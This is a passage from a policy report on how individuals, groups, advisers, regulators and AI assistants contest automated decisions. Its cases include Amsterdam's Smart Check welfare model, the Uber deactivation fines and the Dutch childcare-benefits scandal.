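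Pooled complaints work better for finding an error that repeats. If 15 people who borrowed from the same lender report that the bank still counts loans they have repaid, the lender's data are probably wrong, and the complaints justify an investigation without a statistical test.

### Judging a system alone and in groups

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, tested how people without technical training judge an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had commissioned but never put into use. The algorithm was meant to predict job seekers' chances of finding work, so that counsellors could decide what support to offer. Of the 43 participants, 31 worked in eight groups and 12 worked alone.

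Participants read a mock newspaper article about the algorithm and could then consult 36 sheets, each answering one question about its data, workings, use or purpose. They had to work out whether Harald, a fictional job seeker, could change his data, how the system would rate his chances, what support he would get and whether he could appeal. Each group then had ten minutes to decide whether the agency should use the system.

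People working alone answered 3.2 of the four questions correctly on average, and group members answered 2.2. Education explains some of this gap, since 11 of the 12 people working alone had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. But an all-graduate group also guessed at Harald's chances, which several people working alone had calculated exactly. The researchers suggest that people concentrate better alone.

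The groups were good at questioning the values built into the system. One group compared two job seekers on the sheets. The algorithm gave Martin, who had only compulsory schooling and worked in cleaning, a 52% chance of finding work, and gave Schifteh, who had a degree and was looking for work in IT, a 30% chance. In another group, a social counsellor noticed that the algorithm favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. Three of that group's four members had supported the system, and all three switched to voting against it. The groups didn't need a large sample to find this unfairness because it was visible in the weights.

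Seven of the eight groups rejected the system, but the private votes members cast before and after the discussion were more divided. Ten of the 31 members were in favour before and 11 afterwards, with six switching to yes and five to no. In a group of retired volunteers, support rose from one member to all four, although one said this was only to reach an agreed answer and another was still leaning towards no. In a group of five job seekers that rejected the system, three had privately voted for it both times. Anyone who consults a group should therefore collect secret ballots as well as the group's verdict.

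The two groups made up mainly of job seekers, who had the most at stake, found the task hardest. They averaged 1.5 correct answers, and some members gave up. One said they were "too stupid for that". Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which they understood every word but not the context. Five colleagues from job training, who knew each other, searched the sheets together and all got full marks. Schmude and colleagues attribute much of the difference to trust within the group. They recommend letting people read alone as well as discuss, starting with an easy shared task, asking someone to argue the opposite case, and writing the explanations together with the people they are for.

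People also prefer not to act alone when they imagine challenging a system. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received a fictional letter from their own city, warning that it had found they were renting out their home illegally and could fine them up to €21,750. They also saw an information sheet based on a system that Amsterdam had designed to score reports of illegal holiday rentals but had not put into use.

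All the participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and most would have dealt with their own case first. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined that it had flagged them wrongly, since it would be hard to prove that they had never rented out their home. People who knew little about AI mostly did not want to know how the model worked, because they could not see how that would help them. Only those with experience in AI fairness wanted to examine how the city had built it.

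Participants generally thought contesting the system was more feasible in a group. One would have formed a consortium if others had received the same letter, but would not have challenged the system alone. Others suggested collecting similar cases to find repeated errors, with experts to guide the group and journalists to draw attention to it. Participants did not think correcting the system should be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time a false accusation would cost them.

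All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and were reacting to an imagined accusation. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. Real recipients of such a letter would probably question the system less often.

Specialists largely share the participants' view of collective action. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, who thought that individual challenges mainly help the person who brings them and are less likely to change a system. They considered collective challenges more effective but saw few well-developed ways to bring them in the EU. Schmude and colleagues recommend consulting the public early, and more about a system's values and policies than its technical details. The Austrian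 groups' results support this, since their members could judge whether caring duties should count against women but struggled to calculate a score.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam gave affected people a say while it was still building a system. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had made that choice until then. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the investigations into applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more errors, which would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

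The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It did not use sex or nationality.

#### What the council of recipients objected to

In late 2021, the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through a model was disproportionate. This roughly fits the city's own figures, in which caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of those flags were wrong.

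Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists two more objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and it objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and other variables that could cause bias but continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that anything would have won over the whole council, because its members feared another scandal. They had some reason to, since a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud had contributed to wrongful accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government had resigned over the affair in 2021.

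#### What the tests found

Amsterdam tested its first welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the results to show how much a model's apparent fairness depends on the measure used.

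| Measure for the first model | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model treated people without Dutch nationality worse. On the last, it treated Dutch nationals worse, because a flag against a Dutch person was more often mistaken. The measures give different results because staff judged that about 60% of the people without Dutch nationality in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch nationals. When such rates differ between groups, no realistic model can treat the groups equally on every measure. These rates may be biased, since the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective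 interpretation.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged almost twice as often as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom staff had found worth investigating and more weight to those with nothing to investigate, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents.

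#### How the pilot ended

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In its own summary, the city reported that the model appeared to do better than the old method and reduced false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts are open to doubt, because Lighthouse relied on totals the city calculated for it, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

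The pilot was probably too small to settle whether the model was biased. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, close to the rates in the earlier test, and 18.3% of women, a rate 22% higher, it would take about 2,000 men and 2,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Fewer people would be enough if the pilot's rates were higher, but the apparent reversal of the bias may still be partly due to chance. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing.

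In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and other nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, sees this as choosing a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, answers that the council had always called the old process discriminatory. The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

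The public record of the project is misleading. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Panels, user-run audits and seats on boards

The Participation Council asked whether the problem was large enough to justify the system at all, a question most of the official reviewers had not pressed. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, reached the same conclusion as the council, but he first saw the plan 11 months after the council's letter. He added the technical point that correcting the bias against migrants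 as a whole would not guarantee fairness to migrant women. The council had also expected discrimination, but measuring it took repeat investigations and statistics.

It is hard to find people with both technical knowledge and experience of being investigated, and boards often choose one over the other. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory board on algorithms that began work in 2022, consists of academic experts. Its members can question a fairness test, but they may never have had an investigator come to their home.

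Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that it was not working properly, according to the municipality's published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later the city set up a successor under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The new advisory council has six to 12 members, with seats divided as equally as possible between welfare recipients and organisations that represent them. The city executive appoints members using a profile that it writes, although the council helps to choose later members. Nobody who has completed a term on the old council can join, which makes room for new people but excludes experienced critics.

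The ordinance should help members who find reading or writing hard, because city staff must explain policy questions to them and write up their advice the way those members want. This makes the council dependent on the organisation it advises, though an independent chair checks that the advice reflects members' views.

The executive must expressly weigh the council's advice but does not have to follow it. It can ignore advice that arrives after six weeks, or ten with an extension. The old council took about three months or more to respond to Smart Check, so a response that slow could now come too late. The new council cannot advise on individual complaints, but it can use what it hears from individual recipients to raise a general problem.

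Citizens' panels usually draw on the wider public instead of the people a system affects. Open Research Amsterdam describes European Commission panels in which residents of all member states work in facilitated groups of about 12 and make recommendations on planned policies. Belgium launched a panel on AI in February 2024. Amsterdam held ten dialogues with residents and other stakeholders to shape its general vision for AI. These formats suit broad questions of value, such as whether a city should score welfare applicants at all, but the authority can decline their advice.

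There is little evidence about whether adults with low foundational skills take part in any of these bodies. Accounts of the Participation Council do not describe its members' skills or education. At least nine of the 31 group members in the Austrian study had no more than secondary school, an apprenticeship or vocational training, but the researchers did not test their literacy or numeracy. Organisers can check their recruitment against the skills survey. In a group of 12 adults drawn at random across OECD countries, about four would have low foundational skills and the chance of having none is about 1%, so a panel of that size with none has almost certainly filtered them out during recruitment.

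In a user-run audit, people who use a system or receive its decisions look for harmful patterns themselves. Yurrita and colleagues note that such audits have led to collective challenges. They also mention the "contestation café", a proposed place where people could learn to recognise and contest unfair decisions. Both depend on volunteers with time and interest. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public authorities could fund such groups as long as the groups stay independent.

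Volunteers who share the refusals they received can find repeated errors, but they rarely have enough cases, or approved cases to compare them with, to measure bias. Journalists have overcome this by getting access to the system itself. van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's welfare model through an information request and tested it on anonymised data about residents. In Amsterdam, privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals.

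A council of recipients could use the same arrangement. Members would choose the questions, such as whether the model wrongly flags parents more often than people without children, and an outside statistician would turn them into tests. The choice of questions matters because an analysis can miss a group. The city's own bias analysis, for example, had not looked at whether applicants had children.

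The advisory council would still need a way to make the city respond to its advice. The city could be required to publish its reasons for rejecting any advice to stop a project, and to send the advice and its reasons to elected politicians before testing the system on real applicants. In Amsterdam, that would have brought the advisory council's objections to the city council about a year before the pilot. City council members instead learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

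## Advisers, unions, consumer groups and regulators acting for people

An advisory council can criticise a whole system but does not write individual appeals. For help with an appeal, the bank's applicant would need an intermediary, meaning a person, organisation or tool that carries out part of a challenge for somebody else. A debt adviser could ask the bank for the list of loans, go through it with the applicant and send in the statement. A consumer group could sue the bank for counting repaid loans, perhaps without ever meeting the applicant.

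### What each intermediary takes over

| Intermediary | Steps it can take over | What it still needs from the affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Advice centre or legal aid lawyer | Understanding, showing an error, filing | The letter, the proof and a visit before the deadline |
| Ombudsman | Review | Usually a complaint to the deployer first |
| Union or drivers' group | Finding out, showing an error, filing | The person's own data, and often membership |
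| Consumer or digital-rights group | Showing an error in a system, filing for many people | Signed permission for some claims, nothing for others |
| Regulator | Showing an error by inspecting the deployer's records, and stopping the practice | Usually a complaint, from the person or from a group |
| Dispute body under the Digital Services Act | Review | A case that the user submits |

Advisers do the work that most adults would find hardest. For example, an adviser who deals with the bank every week knows where the form is. But the adviser cannot know that the applicant repaid the kitchen loan, and a three-week wait for an appointment would leave the applicant nine days to appeal.

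Legal aid pays for a lawyer if a person's income is low enough and the government funds that type of case. Governments sometimes expand legal aid after a scandal. Parents caught up in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, described below, could get free legal aid while seeking compensation. In 2022 the Dutch government added a free specialist lawyer for parents whose children had been taken into care, according to its *Additional support for affected parents with children taken into care* (2022).

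Ombudsmen differ in their powers. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can order a bank to correct a mistake, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The customer must first complain to the bank, which generally has eight weeks to answer. The Dutch National Ombudsman, which deals with public agencies, can investigate and publish its findings but cannot force an agency to follow them.

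Unions and drivers' groups can compare their members' cases. The Brussels Times' *Uber Eats drivers rally against 'automated management' in Brussels* reports that "several hundred" couriers complained to a couriers' centre in the city over two years that delivery platforms had cut them off arbitrarily. Such groups still depend on each courier for data. *Pourquoi récupérer vos données ?* (2025), a guide by the Swiss digital-rights association PersonalData.IO, asks Uber Eats couriers to request their own records so they can check their hours and pay and test what the company tells them.

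The dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA) only review contested decisions. A user whose post or account has been restricted by a platform can choose any certified body, pays little or nothing, and should get a decision within 90 days, or 180 if the case is very complex. The platform does not have to follow the decision. Few users turn to these bodies, and they cannot be used to contest a bank's refusal.

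### Laws that let groups act

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator, or to sue the regulator or the company, on their behalf. The body must have public-interest aims and work on data protection. It can claim compensation for the person if national law allows it. Article 80 does not mention requests for one's own data, so the applicant would normally request the list of loans themselves or separately authorise somebody else to request it.

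Member states may also let such bodies complain or sue without anyone's authorisation, though not for compensation. This matters for people who never learn that an AI system was involved in a decision about them. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the German consumer federation could sue Meta under national rules of this kind without identifying the individual people affected.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, covers compensation more fully. It requires every member state to let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers when a company breaks any of the listed EU laws, including the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act. An organisation can sue to stop a practice without the consumers' authorisation. For compensation, each country decides whether consumers must sign up or are included unless they opt out, but consumers from other countries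 must always sign up.

The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. The bank's applicant is a consumer, but a driver for a ride-hailing platform is not, and job applicants and benefit claimants probably aren't either. People the directive doesn't cover have to rely on national laws. Since 2020, a broader Dutch law has let a foundation or association claim damages for almost any group.

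In Colorado, a group that finds a pattern can only take it to the attorney general.

### Six years against Uber

In 2020, drivers in France began challenging Uber through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation. None of them could realistically have carried out the challenge alone. The LDH complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, which passed the complaint to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

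The dates come from the regulators, Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, and Sterling's Reuters report on the last decision, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2020 | LDH complains for 21 drivers, and 151 more join later |
| April 2021 | The Dutch regulator starts its investigation |
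| 11 December 2023 | Fine of €10 million for poor information and obstacles to data access |
| 22 July 2024 | Fine of €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States unlawfully |
| 17 August 2026 | Fine of €824,990,000 for automated deactivations and for not telling drivers enough about them |

The last decision came six years and two months after the complaint, although PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) dates the drivers' complaint to 2019. PersonalData.IO had helped the drivers get their data.

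A driver who tried this alone would have had trouble even getting the data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the decision behind the €10 million fine, says drivers had to open "Help", "Account and app issues" and "Legal concerns", among other menus in the app, to reach the request form. Uber then sent comma-separated files, which a spreadsheet program in France may show as unbroken lines of text because the comma marks decimals there. The notes explaining the values were only in English.

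Uber argued that French drivers have to take an exam that includes basic English. The regulator replied that drivers could make up for a poor English mark with a good mark in other parts of the exam, and that the level of English tested would not have been enough anyway. In February 2022 Uber moved the form to a clearly named privacy centre, and the regulator accepted that this solved the first problem.

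Even a driver who could read the files would not have known whether an employee had looked at the case before Uber closed the account, but the regulators could ask Uber. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that they concluded no human had taken part when, in incidents from 2018 to 2022, the company suspended drivers over suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them over low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber has stopped the violations.

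Anyone may complain to a regulator, so one driver's complaint could legally have started the same investigation, but it would probably have gone no further than most complaints do. The Dutch regulator imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to EU statistics cited by PPC Land. Similar accounts from more than 170 drivers were harder to dismiss as a single driver's dispute. LDH could also add to the complaint and pursue it for years, while a driver who had lost an income needed other work.

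Uber has appealed and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also argued that few drivers were affected, because it removed 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for removal, and leaves out temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income. If accurate, it is a better argument for a smaller fine than for the legality of the decisions. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that Uber *no longer* closes accounts permanently by automated means alone. The courts have not yet settled which account is right.

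None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to claim compensation for them. The drivers had also wanted their data to prove to French labour courts that they were employees, not self-employed. LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) warned that they would get access only after the courts had dealt with Uber's appeal. Uber was still contesting the 2023 fine when the regulator issued the 2026 one.

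A separate case brought money to individual drivers sooner. Worker Info Exchange, a group that supports gig workers, sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of members of a drivers' union. Uber had told the drivers, with no personal contact, that it was closing their accounts for fraud, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber had to explain the decisions and that trade secrets did not justify withholding the information. Uber did not comply, and in October a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The case was more useful to the two drivers it concerned, one from Portugal and one from the UK, but the regulator's investigation covered the practice across Europe.

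### How the parents' files came together

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal began as thousands of separate disputes. The tax authority, which pays the benefit, used risk-scoring software to choose some applications for checking, but staff and strict rules caused much of the harm. Parents who made a small mistake could lose the benefit for the whole year and have to repay it, often tens of thousands of euros.

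Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Helmond, came across the pattern through her husband's childcare agency, whose clients suddenly stopped receiving benefits in 2014. She thought that sending the authority all the information it asked for would solve the problem, but it did not, and nobody would tell the clients why, as she recalls in Utrecht University's *The career of ... Eva González Pérez*. Parents who saw only their own letters might well have thought they had forgotten a form, but it was much less likely that one agency's clients had all made mistakes at the same time.

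An advisory committee later found that the authority had wrongly accused 300 families in this file, known as CAF 11. The authority had treated the smallest mistake as fraud and given no concrete explanation, so the parents could not defend themselves, according to the Dutch magazine LINDA.

One lawyer saw so many of the files partly by luck. If 30 of the 300 families had each gone to a lawyer at one of 1,000 firms, chosen at random, the chance that any firm would have seen two or more of them is about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, every lawyer would have had what looked like a single client with a paperwork problem.

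González Pérez won a first case in 2015, but as in Robodebt, individual wins did not stop the agency. She learned from a whistleblower that the judge was getting only half of the documents. Chris van Dam, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, said when presenting its report in 2020 that officials had sometimes selected information to suit the legal or political outcome they wanted, even when compiling files for a court (*Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). A parent acting alone could hardly have discovered this, because the agency held the missing pages.

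Members of parliament could demand answers from ministers, and two of them, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, led the campaign to investigate the Dutch tax authority (DutchNews.nl, *Ministers face fresh accusations of misleading MPs over child benefit scandal*, 2021). Journalists at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported possible ethnic profiling, which the authority denied. In 2020 it admitted that it had scrutinised 11,000 people more closely because they had dual nationality (DutchNews.nl, 2020), a practice that one family could not have discovered from its own file.

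Parliament then questioned witnesses under oath. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) found that the authority had run the benefit as a "mass process" and rarely looked at individual situations. The inquiry also blamed judges for failing to protect parents. Even parents with good lawyers could lose while the courts accepted the rule that a small mistake could cost a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court changed its position only in October 2019.

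The National Ombudsman had already criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. Years later, in a debate published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer), the politician Luc Stultiens complained that warnings from the ombudsman and others had led to very little.

Compensating the parents has taken longer than the investigation. When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate them, it expected a few thousand victims, but 44,000 people received money. Officials have told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had classed these parents as victims because it assumed that the authority had stopped their benefits without a warning letter. Records of the letters existed, but those in charge blocked their use. The finance ministry did not explicitly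 deny the report, but said it could not know the number without reassessing every file. If the officials are right, at €30,000 or more each, at least €600 million went to people who were not entitled to it.

Any group remedy faces this problem. Asking each parent for proof would have repeated the original injustice, since many no longer had their papers. The agency's own records could have separated most of the cases without burdening the parents. In September 2026 the government was still settling claims for additional damages, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026). In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), a set of questions to the government, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti note that on 25 November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is also liable for harm to the children of an affected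 parent.

### How much difference help makes

Uber and the childcare scandal are unusual cases, so they don't show what an ordinary adviser achieves. Randomised trials are better evidence because chance decides who gets help. None has tested help with automated decisions, but several have tested lawyers in disputes that people often have to argue alone.

Housing cases produced the largest effects. Carroll Seron and colleagues (2001) randomly chose which of 268 poor tenants taken to court by their landlords in New York would get lawyers. Judges ruled against about 22% of the tenants in the group with lawyers and 51% of the others. In Massachusetts, James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy (2013) compared tenants who were offered a lawyer for the whole case with tenants who got only limited help, such as advice on filling in forms. About two-thirds of the tenants offered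 a lawyer for the whole case kept their homes, compared with one-third of those who got limited help.

A trial on unemployment benefits had a very different result. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied people in Massachusetts who had a hearing about their claim and had asked a student legal clinic at Harvard for help. The clinic chose at random whom to offer representation. Of those who received an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed the decision by about 16 days, which matters to somebody without an income.

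Greiner and Pattanayak suggest some reasons. Many of the people the clinic turned away found a representative elsewhere. Those who had found and phoned the clinic may also have been unusually capable of arguing their own case. The officials who ran the hearings asked questions and looked for the facts themselves, so claimants did not need to know how to present a case. This last reason matters for the design of reviews, because an adviser adds less if the bank's reviewer phones the applicant and asks which loans are repaid.

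Comparisons without random allocation usually show large benefits from help, but they are harder to interpret. In Britain, Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn (1989) estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a social security appeal from about 30% to 48%. The US Government Accountability Office (2017) found that people claiming disability benefits at hearings were 2.9 times as likely to succeed with a representative. American representatives in these cases are usually paid only if the claimant wins, so they have good reason to turn down weak claims. Some of the difference therefore reflects their choice of clients.

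Help with challenging an automated decision would probably make the most difference when the affected person has to find evidence, as parents did in the childcare scandal. It would make less difference when the form is simple and one document settles the case. Either way, it can only help as far as evidence exists and the deployer hands it over.

### Who gets help

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in its *Justice Gap* report (2022) that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that seriously affected them. They had asked for help with only about one in four of these problems. The legal aid offices it funds had to turn away about half of the requests they received.

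More money for legal aid would reach people who ask for help and are turned away. It would do little for the three in four problems that never reach an adviser, often because people do not think of them as legal problems or doubt that anyone can help. People may be especially likely to accept a refusal as final when it comes from software.

#### Too few advisers

An adviser who has 1,400 hours a year for clients and spends four hours on each case can handle 350 cases a year. If a lender's faulty data led a bank to wrongly refuse 7,000 people, 20 such advisers would need a year to handle the individual appeals. One successful complaint that made the bank search for closed loans and recalculate the scores could correct all 7,000 refusals without anyone having to appeal.

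Advisers can save time by recording the deployer, the kind of decision and the error in each case, and passing on errors that recur. The Massachusetts trials suggest that people who can manage with a phone call and a checklist may not need a representative, which would leave advisers more time for those who cannot read the letter or are too ill to argue. But it is hard to tell who can manage this way, and advisers who misjudge a client's ability could leave them without the help they need.

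Regulators are short of time too. According to PPC Land, the European Data Protection Board warned in July 2026 that the volume of complaints, partly driven by AI, was stretching national authorities. Winning a case can then take years in court. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

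#### Groups choose their own priorities

Intermediaries with little money have to choose which cases to pursue. A digital-rights group will usually prefer a case that could change a practice over a dispute about one refused credit limit, however clear the error. The group's interests may also conflict with the client's. If a bank offers to raise the limit in return for dropping the complaint, the applicant gains by accepting, but the group loses its chance of a ruling. In Robodebt, cancelling Madeleine Masterton's debt had a similar effect on her case.

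The order in which an authority decides the issues in a complaint also matters. LDH's complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, data transfers abroad and automated deactivation. The Dutch regulator decided on deactivation last, though it was probably the most urgent issue for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, and drivers could not speed up the decision. A group could lessen these conflicts by telling clients at the start which outcomes it will fight for, and by referring clients to an independent adviser before they accept or reject a settlement.

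People whom no group represents are even worse off. French drivers had the support of an organised movement, a human rights organisation and a data-rights association, but scattered customers overcharged by the same insurer may never meet. Public ombudsmen and regulators can partly make up for this by opening investigations without a complaint, if they have the staff.

#### The person has to ask first

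Most intermediaries wait for people to contact them. In the bank's case, the applicant would have to notice that something is wrong, know that an adviser exists, and call while there is still time. Both the bank and the advice centre can make this easier.

The letter could give the phone number of a free adviser who does not work for the bank. Better still, it could include a box the applicant ticks to have the bank send the letter and the list of loans straight to the adviser and pause the 30-day deadline until the first appointment. The adviser would then have the evidence from the start, and the applicant would have only one thing to do. This would lead to more appeals, as deployers may object, but an adviser who sees that a refusal was right can also explain it to the applicant and prevent a needless appeal.

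Advisers can also meet affected people in places they already visit, such as job centres, clinics and food banks. This reaches people who would never look for a lawyer, including many adults with low foundational skills, but it takes staff time that the advisers' offices may need for clients who have already called.

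## AI assistants acting for people

An applicant who can't wait three weeks for a debt adviser can photograph the bank's letter and show it to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini within a minute. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports a UK survey of 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the past two years. Of those, 233 had used a chatbot to discuss the dispute. One person struggling with legal jargon pasted in an email from their own lawyer, according to the Law Gazette.

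### What an assistant can do with the refusal letter

If the letter is dated 3 March, an assistant asked to put it in plain words might write:

> The bank refused to raise your credit limit because your score is 2 points too low and it thinks your debts take up too much of your income. A computer system assessed you. You have until 2 April to tell the bank if you disagree.

The assistant could write the same thing in Polish or read it aloud. It could also confirm that 1,032 is 43% of 2,400, set a reminder for the deadline, and look for possible grounds for an appeal by asking whether a figure is wrong or the bank has missed something. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists similar abilities for dealing with public agencies, and adds that assistants can find their way around official websites, gather supporting documents and send replies.

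An assistant that sees only the letter, though, will find no mistake, because the percentage is correct and 48 is less than 50. The error is in the bank's records, which the assistant cannot see, so it may advise the applicant to cut payments by 72 a month.

The applicant can partly get around this by listing the loans they are still paying. If those come to 912 a month, the assistant can point out the gap of 120 and ask whether any loan used to cost that much. It can then draft the appeal:

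> Your letter says I pay 1,032 a month towards debts. I pay 912. The difference is my kitchen loan, which I have repaid. I attach the lender's statement. Please correct your records, recalculate my score and have a member of staff review the result.

Nothing similar works for the score of 48. Only the bank has the inputs and formula used to calculate it, so an assistant that gives a reason for the score is guessing.

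### Tools that write appeals against insurers

American patients can use AI tools designed for appealing insurance refusals. One of them, Claimable, charges about $50 a case and reports that about three in four users get the refusal reversed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. CareYaya, which makes the free tool Counterforce Health, reports a reversal rate of over 70% in early testing.

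These figures come from the makers and don't show how much the AI helped. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about four in five appealed refusals in 2024, whoever wrote the appeal. In New York the share was almost 53% in 2025, up from 38% in 2019, according to a study in *JAMA* reported by Healthcare Dive. Claimable covers 28 conditions, and its users may have unusually strong cases. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with the same kind of refusal. According to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance is scarce.

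Researchers have graded letters that AI models wrote to insurers, although these were requests for approval and not appeals. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three models on 45 scenarios that doctors had checked. All three averaged over 97% of the available marks, and the graders detected no invented clinical facts. But six kinds of administrative content have to come from sources outside the model. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, only one of 29 letters by ChatGPT-5 contained a false statement, but six had wrong diagnosis codes, and an insurer could reject a well-argued letter over a wrong code. The grades do not show how many letters an insurer would have accepted.

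### Whether better writing wins

The best evidence on outcomes comes from complaints about financial companies. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1.13 million complaints sent through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Using a program that detects AI writing, it found that the share of complaints probably written with AI rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024. Companies offered money or some other remedy in response to 49.3% of these complaints, compared with 39.9% of those probably written by people alone.

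People who use AI may differ from those who don't. To allow for this, Shin and colleagues used two predictors of AI use in each area, how many households have internet access and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. They estimated that using AI raised the chance of a remedy by 6.9 percentage points. This assumes that these predictors affect the outcome only through AI use. Neither predicted the outcome of complaints from before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

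The researchers also ran experiments in which ChatGPT edited real complaints without changing the facts. People playing complaint handlers rated themselves more likely to offer compensation for the edited versions, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from presentation, so two people with equally good cases can get different results because one writes better.

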